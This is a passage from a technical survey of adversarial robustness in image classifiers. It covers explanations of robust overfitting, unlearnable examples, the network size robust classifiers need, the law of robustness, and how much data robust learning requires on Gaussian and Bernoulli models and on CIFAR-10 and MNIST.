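Here q is the average true probability of the assigned labels, L is the Lipschitz constant of the true probability, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the smallest and largest values of its curvature near the image. The bound suggests that label noise should increase with the ambiguity of the original data and, at least while ε is small, with the radius ε. Dong and colleagues found that robust overfitting grows with the radius and shrinks when they train only on the clearest images.

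The bound relies on strong assumptions. The true probability must curve in every direction around the image, so changing any pixel, even an irrelevant one in a corner, must affect that probability. The bound is also uninformative when the original labels are certain, as in the cat example, because then q = 1 and no positive term remains. Dong and colleagues extend the result to attacks on a trained network by bounding how far its predictions are from the true probabilities. But that bound is useful only if many training images lie close together. If every pair is more than 2ε apart, covering the images with balls of radius ε takes one ball per image, and with ten classes the error bound exceeds 1, the largest possible error.

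Their experiments are more informative. They perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once against a robust network, with ε = 16/255, then trained a new network on these fixed images for 1,000 epochs using standard training. Its test error fell, rose clearly, then fell again. The error did not rise this way when they used unperturbed images. So perturbed images can cause overfitting even when the perturbations don't change as the network trains.

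As a control, Dong and colleagues replaced the adversarial perturbations with Gaussian noise, which they made much larger, at 80/255, so that the test error would be similar. They saw no overfitting, which shows that making images harder to recognise is not enough to cause it. They take the control as evidence for label noise, since in their view Gaussian noise doesn't change the true label distribution. That is doubtful, because such heavy noise surely makes some small photographs ambiguous to a person. Adversarial perturbations also differ from Gaussian noise because they push images systematically towards features of other classes. The control shows that this structure matters, but not that it works by changing the true labels.

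In another test, Dong and colleagues replaced the labels. They trained one network adversarially and used its predicted probabilities, after some adjustment, as softer labels for training a second. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell 5.93 points between the best checkpoint and the last with ordinary adversarial training, from 47.35% to 41.42%. With the new labels, it fell only 0.25 points, from 49.05% to 48.80%. This is what one would expect if the copied labels caused the drop, but softer labels also stop a network from becoming extremely confident, which could help for other reasons.

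The label-noise explanation is hard to reconcile with the experiments on fresh networks. Tian and Mao used the same radius throughout, but the copied labels were easy to predict at epoch 80 and much harder at epoch 120. The lower bound on label noise depends on the radius and the photographs, not on the stage of training. For label noise to explain the increase in difficulty, the true labels would seemingly have to shift much more at epoch 120 than at epoch 80, even though the perturbations become shorter. Label noise could still be the cause if later perturbations pointed in directions that changed the true labels more, or if clues left by PGD hid the ambiguity at first.

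Dong and colleagues also kept training far beyond the usual 200 epochs, at a constant learning rate. A small network improved throughout, while a medium-sized one only got worse after its best point. For a fairly large network, robust test error began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs, so robust overfitting need not be permanent. Ordinary training shows the same pattern, double descent over time, when many labels are wrong, and this similarity supports Dong and colleagues' explanation.

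### Are easy or hard examples to blame?

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, attribute robust overfitting to perturbed images that the network already classifies well. They noticed that most training images have a small loss under a weak adversary, while losses vary widely under a strong one. They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, leaving out images whose loss fell in a chosen range.

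Leaving out small-loss images from the beginning prevented robust overfitting, but leaving out large-loss images from around epoch 100 did not. Yu and colleagues then separated the images that already had a small loss before the learning rate dropped from those whose loss became small afterwards, and found that the second group caused most of the overfitting. Their explanation is that the attacks on these images have become too weak for the network, so fitting them further no longer improves its robustness.

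Yinpeng Dong and colleagues, in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021), blame hard examples, which have a large loss and which the network can fit only by memorising them. Tian and Mao mention that the two explanations appear to contradict each other, but much of the conflict disappears because an image's loss changes during training. An image with a large loss at epoch 99 and a small one at epoch 120 is a hard example that the network has just memorised, and it also belongs to the group that Yu and colleagues found most harmful.

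Some of the conflict remains, because leaving out large-loss images at epoch 100 did not prevent robust overfitting. Memorising hard images is therefore probably not the only cause.

The experiment with small-loss images also doesn't show that these images are a distinct and harmful kind of data. Adversarial training eventually gives almost every training image a small loss, so leaving out an image once its loss is small amounts to early stopping for each image separately. The experiment does show that robust overfitting requires the network to keep reducing losses that are already low, but that would follow from nearly every explanation.

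Yu and colleagues then kept all the images but prevented their losses from falling below 1.5, which corresponds to giving the correct class a probability of 22%. One version scaled smaller losses up to 1.5. Against 20-step PGD, its best robust accuracy was 56.90%, compared with 52.29% for ordinary adversarial training, and it hardly declined afterwards. Against AutoAttack, a stronger collection of attacks, it reached only 28.12%, compared with 47.99%. Most of the apparent gain came from making PGD less effective at finding bad perturbations. A second version, which raised the losses by perturbing the network's weights, was also robust to AutoAttack, with an accuracy of 50.70% at its best checkpoint and 50.32% at its last. So preventing very small losses can reduce robust overfitting, though the first version's results aren't evidence for this.

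### Features that several classes share

Wei and colleagues look at which features the network uses. The last layer of a classifier computes a score for each class by multiplying every feature by a weight and adding the products. For each class, they average these products over perturbed test images of that class, which gives a profile of the features that support it. They then measure how similar the profiles are and add up the positive similarities over all ordered pairs of classes, which gives a total of at most 90 for ten classes.

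On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, this total rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 at the most robust checkpoint, then fell to 9.0 by the end of training. The network thus came to rely on features shared between classes, such as the wheels of cars and trucks, and later largely stopped using them. In ordinary training, the total was lower and changed little in the later epochs.

A small model shows why a network might stop using useful features. Each of its three classes has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares another. A feature is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ when present, and zero when absent. The classifier gives weight w₁ to a class's own feature and weight w₂ to each of the two features the class shares. Training maximizes the average margin under attack, measured against the closest rival class, with a penalty on large weights.

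For an image of class 1, the shared features give class 1 two contributions and each rival one. The feature that separates class 1 from class 2 is therefore the one it shares with class 3, and the other way round. The closest rival is the one for which the separating feature happens to be weak. The smaller of two such features has mean μ − σ/√π, and the adversary can reduce each comparison by 2ε. The average worst margin is then

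w₁(μ − 2ε) + w₂(μ − σ/√π − 2ε).

If μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the second bracket becomes negative once ε exceeds about 0.36, so training sets w₂ to zero. The first bracket stays positive up to ε = 0.5. Yet Wei and colleagues prove that raising w₂ always increases the probability of classifying an image robustly, provided w₂ does not exceed w₁. Lowering the training loss can therefore reduce robust accuracy, because the loss depends on the size of the margin, while accuracy depends only on whether the margin is positive.

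This shows clearly how minimising a robust loss can discard helpful information, but it doesn't describe robust overfitting itself. The model is a comparison of the final classifiers at different radii, with no stage at which the network first learns the shared features and then loses them. That part of the explanation depends on the measurements, in which total similarity falls together with robust accuracy. The fall in similarity could still be a symptom of some other change in the network.

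Wei and colleagues have their own explanation for why softer labels help. A label that gives a car some probability of being a truck reduces the penalty for using wheels, a feature the two classes share. When they trained with such labels, the network kept most of its shared features and its robustness. Dong and colleagues would say that the same labels help because they describe the perturbed images more accurately. Both explanations predict that softer labels will reduce robust overfitting, so the labels' success doesn't favour either one.

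### Perturbations that make data too easy

Perturbations can also harm generalisation by making the training data too easy to fit. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) used small perturbations to try to stop others from training networks on people's photographs without permission. They chose the perturbations to make the training loss as low as possible, the reverse of an adversarial attack. A network trained on CIFAR-10 images altered in this way fits them quickly, but its accuracy on unaltered test images is only about 20%, compared with about 95% for a network trained on unaltered images.

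Perturbations can make training data harder to learn from by adding a pattern that predicts the label. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = ±1, and we add ε·y·v to each training image, where v is a random pattern of +1s and −1s, one for each of the 3,072 colour values. With ε = 8/255, this moves the score ⟨v, x⟩ by 96 in the direction of the correct label. In unaltered photographs, colour values have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the score typically varies by only about 14. A linear classifier can therefore separate the altered classes almost perfectly without using anything in the photographs themselves. Once a network has learned the pattern, its loss is close to zero, so further training teaches it little about what the classes look like. Unaltered test images don't contain the pattern, so the network's accuracy on them is no better than chance.

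Huang and colleagues' perturbations are less uniform than this but seem to work in much the same way. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021), Da Yu and colleagues found that, for several such methods, a linear classifier could separate the perturbations by class almost perfectly.

Adversarial training with the same radius weakens the shortcut. In the linear example, the adversary can remove the planted pattern completely by subtracting ε·y·v from each image, so the network must use the photograph.

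This data set would look very easy in an induced distribution experiment. If the test images also had the planted pattern, a network trained on the data set from scratch would classify nearly all of them correctly. A low error in that experiment therefore shows only that the perturbed training and test images share something learnable, which may not help a network classify ordinary photographs.

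## Why can a robust classifier have to be more complex than an accurate one?

Sometimes a simple function fits the data points, but only a complicated one fits the perturbation sets around them. Robust learning may then take more data, a larger network or both, however well the training algorithm works.

### The staircase

Raghunathan and colleagues built a regression problem with this property. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and the few others are ε above or below a whole number, where ε is less than 1/2. The correct output is the nearest whole number plus some noise. If k is the whole number nearest to an input, that input's perturbation set is {k − ε, k, k + ε}.

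The correct function is constant on each of these sets, so it is robust as well as accurate, and with unlimited data the two goals don't conflict. It coincides with the line y = x on the whole numbers, but it is a staircase over the full set of inputs.

The learner fits a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, with a penalty for curvature. With squared error as the loss, standard and adversarial training are both convex problems here, so a computer can solve them exactly, and poor optimisation can't explain any difference between the results.

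A small version without noise shows what can go wrong. The steps are the whole numbers from 0 to 9, ε = 0.25, and 1% of inputs lie beside a whole number. Steps 0 to 4 each have probability 19%, and steps 5 to 9 each have probability 1%. Each learner picks the least curved function that fits its training data exactly.

Suppose the training set contains only the inputs 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, as more than a quarter of all training sets with 20 examples do. The standard learner fits the line y = x. This is right at all ten whole numbers and off by 0.25 at the points beside them, so its mean squared error on new data is 0.01 × 0.25², or about 0.0006. The adversarial learner has to output 0 at −0.25, 0 and 0.25, then 1 at 0.75, 1 and 1.25, and so on. Its curve is a wavy staircase with a slope of only 0.13 where the data end, at 4.25. It continues from there in a straight line and predicts 4.6 at 9.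 Its mean squared error is about 0.42, nearly 700 times that of the line, and all of this error comes from the rare steps missing from the training set.

With 500 examples, the training set includes all ten steps about 97% of the time. When it does, the adversarial learner predicts the correct value at every possible input. The standard learner has trained on only about five of the points beside whole numbers and still gets most of the others wrong.

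This version exaggerates the harm, because a large enough curvature penalty would turn the adversarial learner's staircase back into the line. In their simulations, Raghunathan and colleagues tuned the penalty separately for each method and sample size to minimize clean error. Adversarial training still had higher clean error than standard training with few examples, such as 40, but lower clean error with many, such as 25,000. Its robust error was lower at every sample size. Adding randomly chosen perturbed points to the training set also raised clean error at small sample sizes, so the harm comes from having to fit the extra points rather than from the adversary choosing the worst ones.

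If the steps have no height, the correct function is a flat line, and adversarial training helps even with few examples. It forces the curve to be level around each training point, making it less sensitive to noise. Raghunathan and colleagues saw a similar effect on MNIST, where adversarial training lowered clean error, most of all for small training sets.

On CIFAR-10, they trained networks on subsets ranging from a fortieth of the data to all of it, with perturbation radii from 1/255 to 4/255. Adversarial training gave a higher clean error than standard training, but the difference shrank as the training set grew, as in the staircase. They did not measure how complex the trained networks were, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

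### Fitting the perturbed training set

For a neural network, the number of parameters is a natural measure of complexity. Suppose that points from different classes are always at least 2r apart and that ε is smaller than r, so that perturbation sets from different classes can't overlap. A robust classifier then exists. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, write one down for two classes A and B:

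f(x) = ( dist(x, B) − dist(x, A) ) / ( dist(x, A) + dist(x, B) ).

It equals 1 on A and −1 on B, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/r. The remaining question is how large a network must be to compute such a function.

A network that doesn't need to be robust can fit n distinct points with only about √n parameters, up to logarithmic factors. Li and colleagues prove that if ε is below r/2, a network with on the order of nd nonzero weights can reach zero robust training error, again up to logarithmic factors. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million.

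Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, show how the cost depends on the ratio ρ = ε/r, with distances measured in the Euclidean norm. As long as ρ is at most 1/(5n√d), robustness adds nothing to the order of √n parameters. For data the size of CIFAR-10, however, that means a ratio below about 0.00000007, which is far too small to matter. Once ρ exceeds 1/(5√d), the number of parameters in their construction grows like nd²ρ⁴. (They count weights that are zero, so this isn't directly comparable with the figure from Li and colleagues.)

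They also prove that some data sets force the first layer to have at least ρ²·min(n − 1, d) neurons. With ρ = 1/2 and the dimensions of CIFAR-10, the bound is 768 neurons, which means about 2.4 million weights in that layer if the network is fully connected. Modern networks can be this large, which fits the observation that they reach 100% robust accuracy on the training set.

### Being robust on new data

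Robust classification of unseen data can require a far larger network. If all we know is that the classes are well separated, even accuracy on clean data can require a network whose size is exponential in the input dimension d. Real networks do classify clean images well, so Li and colleagues also assume that a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly. A linear classifier is then enough for clean data, but robust classification can still require a network of exponential size.

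Their construction places the first d − 1 coordinates on a grid, with K possible values for each coordinate and neighbouring values at least 2r apart. Every grid position holds one data point with an arbitrary label. The last coordinate is slightly above 1/2 for one class and slightly below it for the other, so a linear classifier can separate the classes using this coordinate alone. But an adversary can set it to exactly 1/2, so a robust classifier has to memorize the label of every grid position. With K = 10 and d = 11, there are ten billion positions.

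A network with too few parameters can't store so many arbitrary labels, because its VC dimension grows only polynomially with the number of parameters. The theorem concerns ReLU networks, whose neurons output the larger of their input and zero. For small r and any radius ε below r, there are two linearly separable sets in the unit cube, 2r apart, on which every ReLU network with fewer than about (1/2r)^((d−1)/6) parameters has a robust error above some positive constant. The theorem requires the data distribution to put enough probability on every part of the two sets. The same argument works for any family of models whose VC dimension is polynomial in the number of parameters.

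This is an extreme worst case, since the labels follow no pattern without the last coordinate. Learning a robust classifier here would also take exponentially many training examples, because no learner can predict an arbitrary label at a position it has not seen. Photographs are surely more regular than this. Li and colleagues conjecture that limited expressive power causes the poor robust accuracy of real networks, but the theorem doesn't establish this for images. When Rice and colleagues doubled the width of their network, its final robust error fell by less than three points, which is compatible with the conjecture and with many other explanations.

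Data with fewer underlying dimensions can be easier. Many researchers believe that natural images lie near a curved surface, or manifold, of dimension k much smaller than d. Li and colleagues prove that if the data lie exactly on a sufficiently regular manifold of this kind, a robust network needs a number of parameters that is exponential in roughly k instead of d. More precisely, the bound is of order

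( √d / (r − ε) )^(k̃),

up to logarithmic factors, where k̃ is of order k·log d and r and ε now refer to the largest change in any coordinate. They also prove that exponential growth in k is unavoidable in the worst case.

The theorem is of limited help because it considers only perturbations that stay on the manifold, and an adversary who changes pixels freely will usually leave it. The parameter count it gives is also enormous for MNIST, which has 784 pixels and an estimated intrinsic dimension of about 10. Since r − ε is below 1/2, the base of the power is at least 56, and even an exponent of 10 would give about 3 × 10¹⁷ parameters.

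### A cheaper classifier that only memorises robustness

Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, ask how large a network must be to have low clean test error, low robust training error and high robust test error, as adversarially trained networks do. They assume that the inputs are bounded, that the two classes are more than 2ε apart, and that some network whose size is polynomial in d has almost no clean error but a substantial robust error.

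Starting from that clean classifier, they alter it only near the training data:

- within ε of a training point, the new classifier outputs that point's label;
- everywhere else, it agrees with the clean classifier.

The separation between the classes guarantees that these neighbourhoods never give contradictory instructions. The new classifier is perfectly robust on the training set and as accurate as before on clean data, but it has gained no robustness around most new points. A ReLU network can approximate it with about nd parameters more than the clean classifier has. Li and Li contrast this with true robustness:

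| Type of classifier | Number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Accurate on clean data | polynomial in d (assumed) |
| Also robust on the n training points | polynomial in d, plus about nd, is enough |
| Robust on new data | exponential in d for some distributions |

The hierarchy compares the complexity that suffices for memorisation with the complexity that robustness requires in the worst case. For an easy distribution, the last row could require as little complexity as the first. The construction also depends on most test points lying outside the neighbourhoods of the training points. If the training set covered the whole distribution, memorising it would make the classifier truly robust, but this is unlikely for photographs.

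A low-complexity memorising solution exists, but training might not find it, so Li and Li also analyse adversarial training of a two-layer convolutional network on artificial data. Each input consists of several patches, only one of which contains a meaningful signal. They prove that training passes through three stages and ends with the network memorising its perturbed training data. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) argues similarly that in ordinary training, if robust features are harder to fit than simple ones, a network that minimises its training error will tend to learn the simple ones and may have low robust accuracy.

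### The law of robustness

Another line of work measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a function with few parameters can fit noisy data only by being steep somewhere. Their theorem has the following assumptions:

- The n training inputs are independent draws from a d-dimensional distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, or from a mixture of a limited number of such distributions.
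- The labels lie between −1 and 1 and are noisy, with an average variance σ² > 0 once the input is known.
- The function has p parameters of at most polynomial size, and its output changes in a controlled way when they change.

Isoperimetry means that every smooth function is nearly constant on most of the data. If f has Lipschitz constant L, the probability that f(x) differs from its mean by at least t is at most 2·exp(−dt²/2cL²), where d is the input dimension and c is a constant. Gaussian inputs and uniform inputs on a sphere have this property when scaled to a length of about 1.

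Under these assumptions, with high probability, every such function whose mean squared training error is at most σ² − η satisfies

L ≥ constant × η·√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. A function that fits the noise and has a Lipschitz constant of order 1 therefore needs on the order of nd parameters, while n parameters would normally be enough just to fit the data.

To derive the formula, suppose the labels are fair coin tosses of ±1, and take a single function f with Lipschitz constant L. Because f stays near its mean on most inputs, it can't often be near both +1 and −1. For at least one of these values, the probability that f is near it is at most about exp(−d/L²). About half the training points have that label, so the probability that f fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants. With N functions to choose from, the probability that at least one fits is at most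 N times this bound. A class with p bounded parameters can be approximated well by N functions, with log N of order p. A fit is therefore very unlikely unless p is at least of order nd/L², and solving for L gives the law.

Bubeck and Sellke also show that about nd parameters are enough for typical high-dimensional data. Random points on a sphere lie far apart, so one can place a small bump of the right sign around each training point and set the function to zero elsewhere. Storing n points in d dimensions, along with their labels, takes n(d + 1) numbers.

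### What the law implies for 50,000 images

The table gives √(nd/p) for CIFAR-10 and several network sizes. The last column replaces d with 30 for illustration, because images probably vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels.

| Parameters p | √(nd/p), d = 3,072 | √(nd/p), d = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 | 5.5 |
| 1 million | 12 | 1.2 |
| 10 million | 3.9 | 0.39 |
| 154 million | 1.0 | 0.10 |

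If images are scaled to be about one unit apart and labels are ±1, any function that fits both labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least about 2. The law therefore adds information only when its bound is greater than about 2. It seems to restrict a network with ten million parameters when d = 3,072, but it does not when d = 30.

The constants matter even more. In *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, Peter (2026) proves a version with every constant written out, in which the square root is multiplied by η/512 and p by a logarithm of at least 3.9. In the most favourable case, with coin-toss labels fitted exactly and c = 1, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant for 50,000 parameters is at most 0.055. For data of this size, the bound reaches 1 only if the network has about 150 parameters or fewer. Peter did not try to optimise the constants, so the true threshold may be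 far higher, but we can't currently use the law to work out how large a network for CIFAR-10 has to be.

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with experiments but stressed that the comparison was speculative. In the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped at about 200,000 parameters and kept improving up to about 3 million. Assuming an effective dimension between 15 and 150, Bubeck and Sellke used the law to estimate 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet they estimated 10 to 100 billion, well above the number in robust networks at the time. These estimates set all constants to 1 and treat the images that good models get wrong as if their labels were noise.

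The law also applies only to functions whose training error is below the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke point out that it therefore doesn't apply if training stops once the error reaches that level, and they connect this with the success of early stopping against robust overfitting.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The limit on the size of the parameters is necessary in general, since three-layer networks with unbounded weights can violate the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves that two-layer networks don't need this limit if their activation function is piecewise linear, as in ReLU networks. With m neurons, the Lipschitz constant is at least of order √(n/m), up to a logarithmic factor. Apart from that factor, this settles an earlier conjecture for these networks. The proof uses the fact that a function can't have a sharp kink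 unless it is steep nearby, so the Lipschitz constant already limits the weights that matter.

Peter relaxes other conditions, including the independence of the training examples and the strength of the concentration. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the concentration condition altogether and allows any distribution on a bounded region, which changes the result much more. For functions with p parameters, the lower bound falls from √(nd/p) to √(n/p), so the theorem no longer implies that a smooth fit needs d times as many parameters as data points.

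They also prove that L must be at least of order η·n^(1/d) for every function, however many parameters it has. This is because, as more points fill a bounded region, some with different noisy labels end up close together, and a function that fits them has to change quickly. In high dimensions there is so much room between points that this effect is small. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004, and the theorem divides it by a constant of more than 700. Reaching n^(1/d) = 10 would take 10³⁰⁷² images.

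None of these theorems mentions robust test error, and Bubeck and Sellke called its relation to the law an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, try to connect the two for squared loss and perturbations of Euclidean length up to ε. Their starting point is simple. Moving an input by ε changes the output by at most Lε, so the robust training loss is at most (√T + Lε)², where T is the clean training loss. On new data, the robust loss can't be below the noise level σ². Therefore

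robust generalisation gap ≥ σ² − (√T + Lε)².

If σ² = 0.25, T = 0.09 and Lε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.4² = 0.09. This lower bound rises towards 0.16 as the function gets smoother, provided it still fits the noise equally well.

More and colleagues combine this inequality with an upper bound on the Rademacher complexity of smooth functions. They conclude that L must still be of order n^(1/d) in general, but that the bound depends on ε for functions whose robust loss has a mean square of at most r. This contrast is doubtful because the loss never exceeds 4, so setting r = 16 excludes no function and the dependence on ε remains. The second bound also does not involve the number of parameters, and it requires η to exceed a constant times n^(−1/d). For CIFAR-10, n^(−1/d) is 0.996, so the bound almost certainly does not apply there. The inequality above is more useful than the results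 they derive from it.

### Why a small Lipschitz constant is not enough

A small Lipschitz constant L provides a guarantee around a correctly classified input. If the score there is 0.5 and L = 2, no perturbation with Euclidean length below 0.25 can change the score's sign. But the guarantee requires the classifier to label the new input correctly and by a sufficient margin. For example, a constant function has L = 0 but misclassifies every example of the class it doesn't predict.

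The function made of bumps fails on new data for the same reason as the counterexample to Tian's bound. If the training set is 50,000 random points on the unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the points are almost certainly all more than 1.3 apart. The score can then fall from ±1 at each point to 0 at a distance of 0.5. This function has L = 2, fits every training label and withstands any perturbation shorter than 0.5 on the training set. But at a new random point its score is almost certainly 0, which gives no information about the label, even if a linear classifier could easily learn the rule behind the labels.

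For classifiers, the Lipschitz constant L also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Dividing all scores by 100 divides L by 100 without changing any predictions, as von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Price of Robustness*. They replace L with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, which rescaling does not affect. Their theorem applies to a classifier that fits the training data clearly better than any classifier in its class can do on new data. Under isoperimetry and some regularity conditions, they prove that this classifier's average distance is at most of order √(p/nd) when p is at least n and d is large. Here p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the class, which plays the role of the parameter count. A classifier can have a large average distance and still make wrong predictions, so this measure needs to be combined with accuracy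 on new data.

A classifier's Lipschitz constant is its steepest slope anywhere, which may occur in a region with almost no data, so a large constant does not prove that the classifier is fragile in practice. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noisy labels exactly while its squared slope, averaged over the data distribution, is exponentially small.

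## How many more examples can robust learning need?

Li and colleagues' grid can take exponentially many examples to learn robustly, but only because its labels follow no pattern that survives an attack. Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning can also take far more data than ordinary learning in a very simple problem, where the points form two round clusters and a linear classifier is the best choice with or without an adversary.

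### Two Gaussian clusters

In the Gaussian model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = yθ + σg,

where θ is a fixed vector that the learner doesn't know and g has d independent standard normal coordinates. Positive examples cluster around θ and negative ones around −θ. Schmidt and colleagues give θ a length of √d, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1, and let σ grow like d^(1/4). In high dimensions the noise in any single coordinate is then much larger than the signal, but a classifier can add up weak evidence from all the coordinates.

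At this noise level, one training example is enough for a clean error of 1%. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result, w = θ + σg, as its weights. On new examples the margin has an average of ⟨w, θ⟩, which is close to d, and a standard deviation of σ‖w‖₂, which is about σ²√d. If σ = c·d^(1/4), the standard deviation is about c²d, so the average margin is about 1/c² standard deviations above zero however large d is. With c = 1/2 this is four standard deviations, and the clean error is about 0.003%.

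An adversary lowers the margin of a linear classifier by ε‖w‖₁. Suppose the learner averages n examples, each multiplied by its label, so that w = θ + (σ/√n)g. The noise hardly affects ⟨w, θ⟩, because positive and negative errors cancel in that sum. They don't cancel in ‖w‖₁, which adds up absolute values. As long as σ/√n is much larger than 1, the weights have an average size of about 0.8σ/√n, and the adversary lowers the margin by about

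0.8·ε·σ·d/√n.

This is less than d only if n exceeds 0.64ε²σ², which is of order ε²√d. With few examples, most of the adversary's power comes from noise in the weights, and averaging more examples reduces that noise.

The table shows this calculation for d = 100 million, σ = 50 and ε = 1/4, with every coordinate of θ equal to +1 or −1. Margins are in millions.

| Examples averaged | Average clean margin | Lost to the adversary | Average worst-case margin |
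|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 998 | −898 |
| 25 | 100 | 200 | −100 |
| 100 | 100 | 102 | −2 |
| 400 | 100 | 54 | 46 |
| 2,500 | 100 | 29 | 71 |

A learner that knew θ exactly would lose 25. With 400 examples the standard deviation of the margin is only about 1.3 million, so the robust error is practically zero.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that averaging reaches a robust error of 1% with a constant times ε²√d examples, for ε up to 1/4. If ε is below d^(−1/4)/4, a single example is enough, so robustness to such small perturbations requires no extra data. For a fixed ε, raising d from 10⁴ to 10⁸ multiplies the number of examples needed for robust learning by 100, while one example is still enough for clean accuracy.

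### A limit for every learner

Schmidt and colleagues show that no algorithm can learn from far fewer examples than averaging needs. In their proof, they draw θ at random from a standard normal distribution. After n examples, the best estimate of θ is the average shrunk towards zero, and its coordinates have a typical size of √(n/(σ²+n)).

If every coordinate of this estimate is at most ε, the adversary can subtract the estimate from each positive example and add it to each negative one. To anyone who knows only the training data, the perturbed examples of the two classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can do better than chance. The largest of d normal coordinates is about √(2 log d) times the typical size. Allowing for this, the expected robust error is at least (1 − 1/d)/2 whenever

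n ≤ ε²σ²/(8 log d).

Since σ² is of order √d, this bound matches the number of examples that averaging needs, up to a factor of log d. It applies to neural networks as well as linear classifiers, even with unlimited computing time. Without seeing the classifier, the adversary can use the training data to compute one perturbation per class that defeats any classifier learned from those data.

The logarithm and the constant make a big difference at realistic sizes. For the values in the table, the bound rules out learning from one example but not from two. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) closed the gap by deriving the lowest possible robust error for every n. The best rule moves each coordinate of the estimate towards zero by ε and ignores any coordinate smaller than ε, since the adversary could erase it. With d, σ and ε as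 in the table and a random θ, the paper's formula gives a robust error of 1% at about 40 examples, while plain averaging needs more than 100. For fixed ε, the formula also implies that the number of examples the best learner needs grows like √d/log d. The lower bound therefore has the right order, and averaging needs more examples than the best rule by a logarithmic factor.

### When thresholding removes the cost

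Schmidt and colleagues' second model, the Bernoulli model, has binary inputs, like the nearly black-and-white images of MNIST. Here θ is a vector of +1s and −1s, and each coordinate of an input equals yθᵢ with probability 1/2 + τ and −yθᵢ otherwise. τ is of order d^(−1/4), so one example is again enough to classify clean inputs accurately.

If d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, each coordinate is right 60% of the time. Two examples of the same class agree in a given coordinate with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so they agree in 5,200 coordinates on average, with a standard deviation of 50. A learner that compares new inputs with its one training example misclassifies an input only if a same-class pair agrees in fewer than 5,000 coordinates, which is four standard deviations below the average.

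This learner is a linear classifier with weights of ±1 and an average margin of 5,200 − 4,800 = 400. The adversary can lower the margin by 10,000ε, so the classifier fails on most inputs once ε exceeds 0.04. With unlimited data the learner could use θ itself as its weights, which would raise the average margin to 2,000 and the tolerable ε to about 0.2. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no linear classifier has a robust error below 1/6 when ε exceeds 3τ, here 0.3. They also prove that for smaller ε a linear learner needs at least on the order of ε²d/log d examples to do clearly better than chance. When ε is comparable to τ, this is again about √d, ignoring the logarithm.

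The problem disappears if the classifier replaces every non-negative coordinate with +1 and every negative one with −1 before applying the weights. The original coordinates are all ±1, so no perturbation with ε below 1 can change the resulting values. One example is then enough for a robust error of 1%.

Learning in the Gaussian and Bernoulli models requires the same amount of data for clean accuracy but very different amounts for robustness. A non-linear classifier removes the need for extra data in the Bernoulli model but has no advantage over a linear one in the Gaussian model. An estimate of how much extra data robustness requires therefore means little without the distribution and the class of classifiers it applies to.

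The type of attack also matters. Thresholding doesn't help against an adversary who can change a few coordinates by any amount, because it can't restore a coordinate that has switched sign. In the example above, flipping about 200 of the 10,000 coordinates cancels the average advantage. *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021) analyses such attacks on Gaussian data. The adversary rewrites coordinates of its choice so that they no longer depend on the label, and the classifier can do no better than the best rule for the remaining coordinates.

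### Experiments with smaller training sets

To see whether real images behave similarly, Schmidt and colleagues trained convolutional networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. SVHN was especially useful because it has more than 600,000 training images. They tested the networks with 20-step PGD. For each subset size and test radius, they kept the best result over several training radii and, on SVHN, two network sizes. On all three data sets, the networks needed many more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than without one. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

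On the full CIFAR-10 training set, their network fitted nearly all of the perturbed images, but its robust test accuracy was only 47%, the best published figure in 2018. They suggested that CIFAR-10 might be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly.

But a lack of data was probably only part of the explanation. Rice, Wong and Kolter later reached 56.8% with the same 50,000 images, mainly by stopping training at the right time. The subsampling curves measure how much data one training method needs, and a better method could need less, whereas the theorem about Gaussian clusters is the only result here that applies to every method.

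The thresholding experiment is closer to a test of the theory. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of their MNIST network with two fixed channels, ReLU(x − ε) and ReLU(x − (1 − ε)), where x is a pixel's brightness between 0 and 1. Both channels output zero for a black pixel, even if an adversary changes it by up to ε. This layer greatly reduced the number of images needed for robust accuracy. At ε = 0.1, it gave nearly state-of-the-art robustness with no other change to the architecture or training. The original network could have learned the same filters, so the new layer added no capacity. On CIFAR-10, where most pixels have intermediate values, thresholding made no significant difference.

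Part of the robustness measured on MNIST, however, is a failure to respond to changes that alter which digit people see. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes digits altered within the permitted radius that people label differently than robust networks do. Some of these networks had a mathematical guarantee that their answer would not change. The paper concludes that MNIST is "far from being solved".

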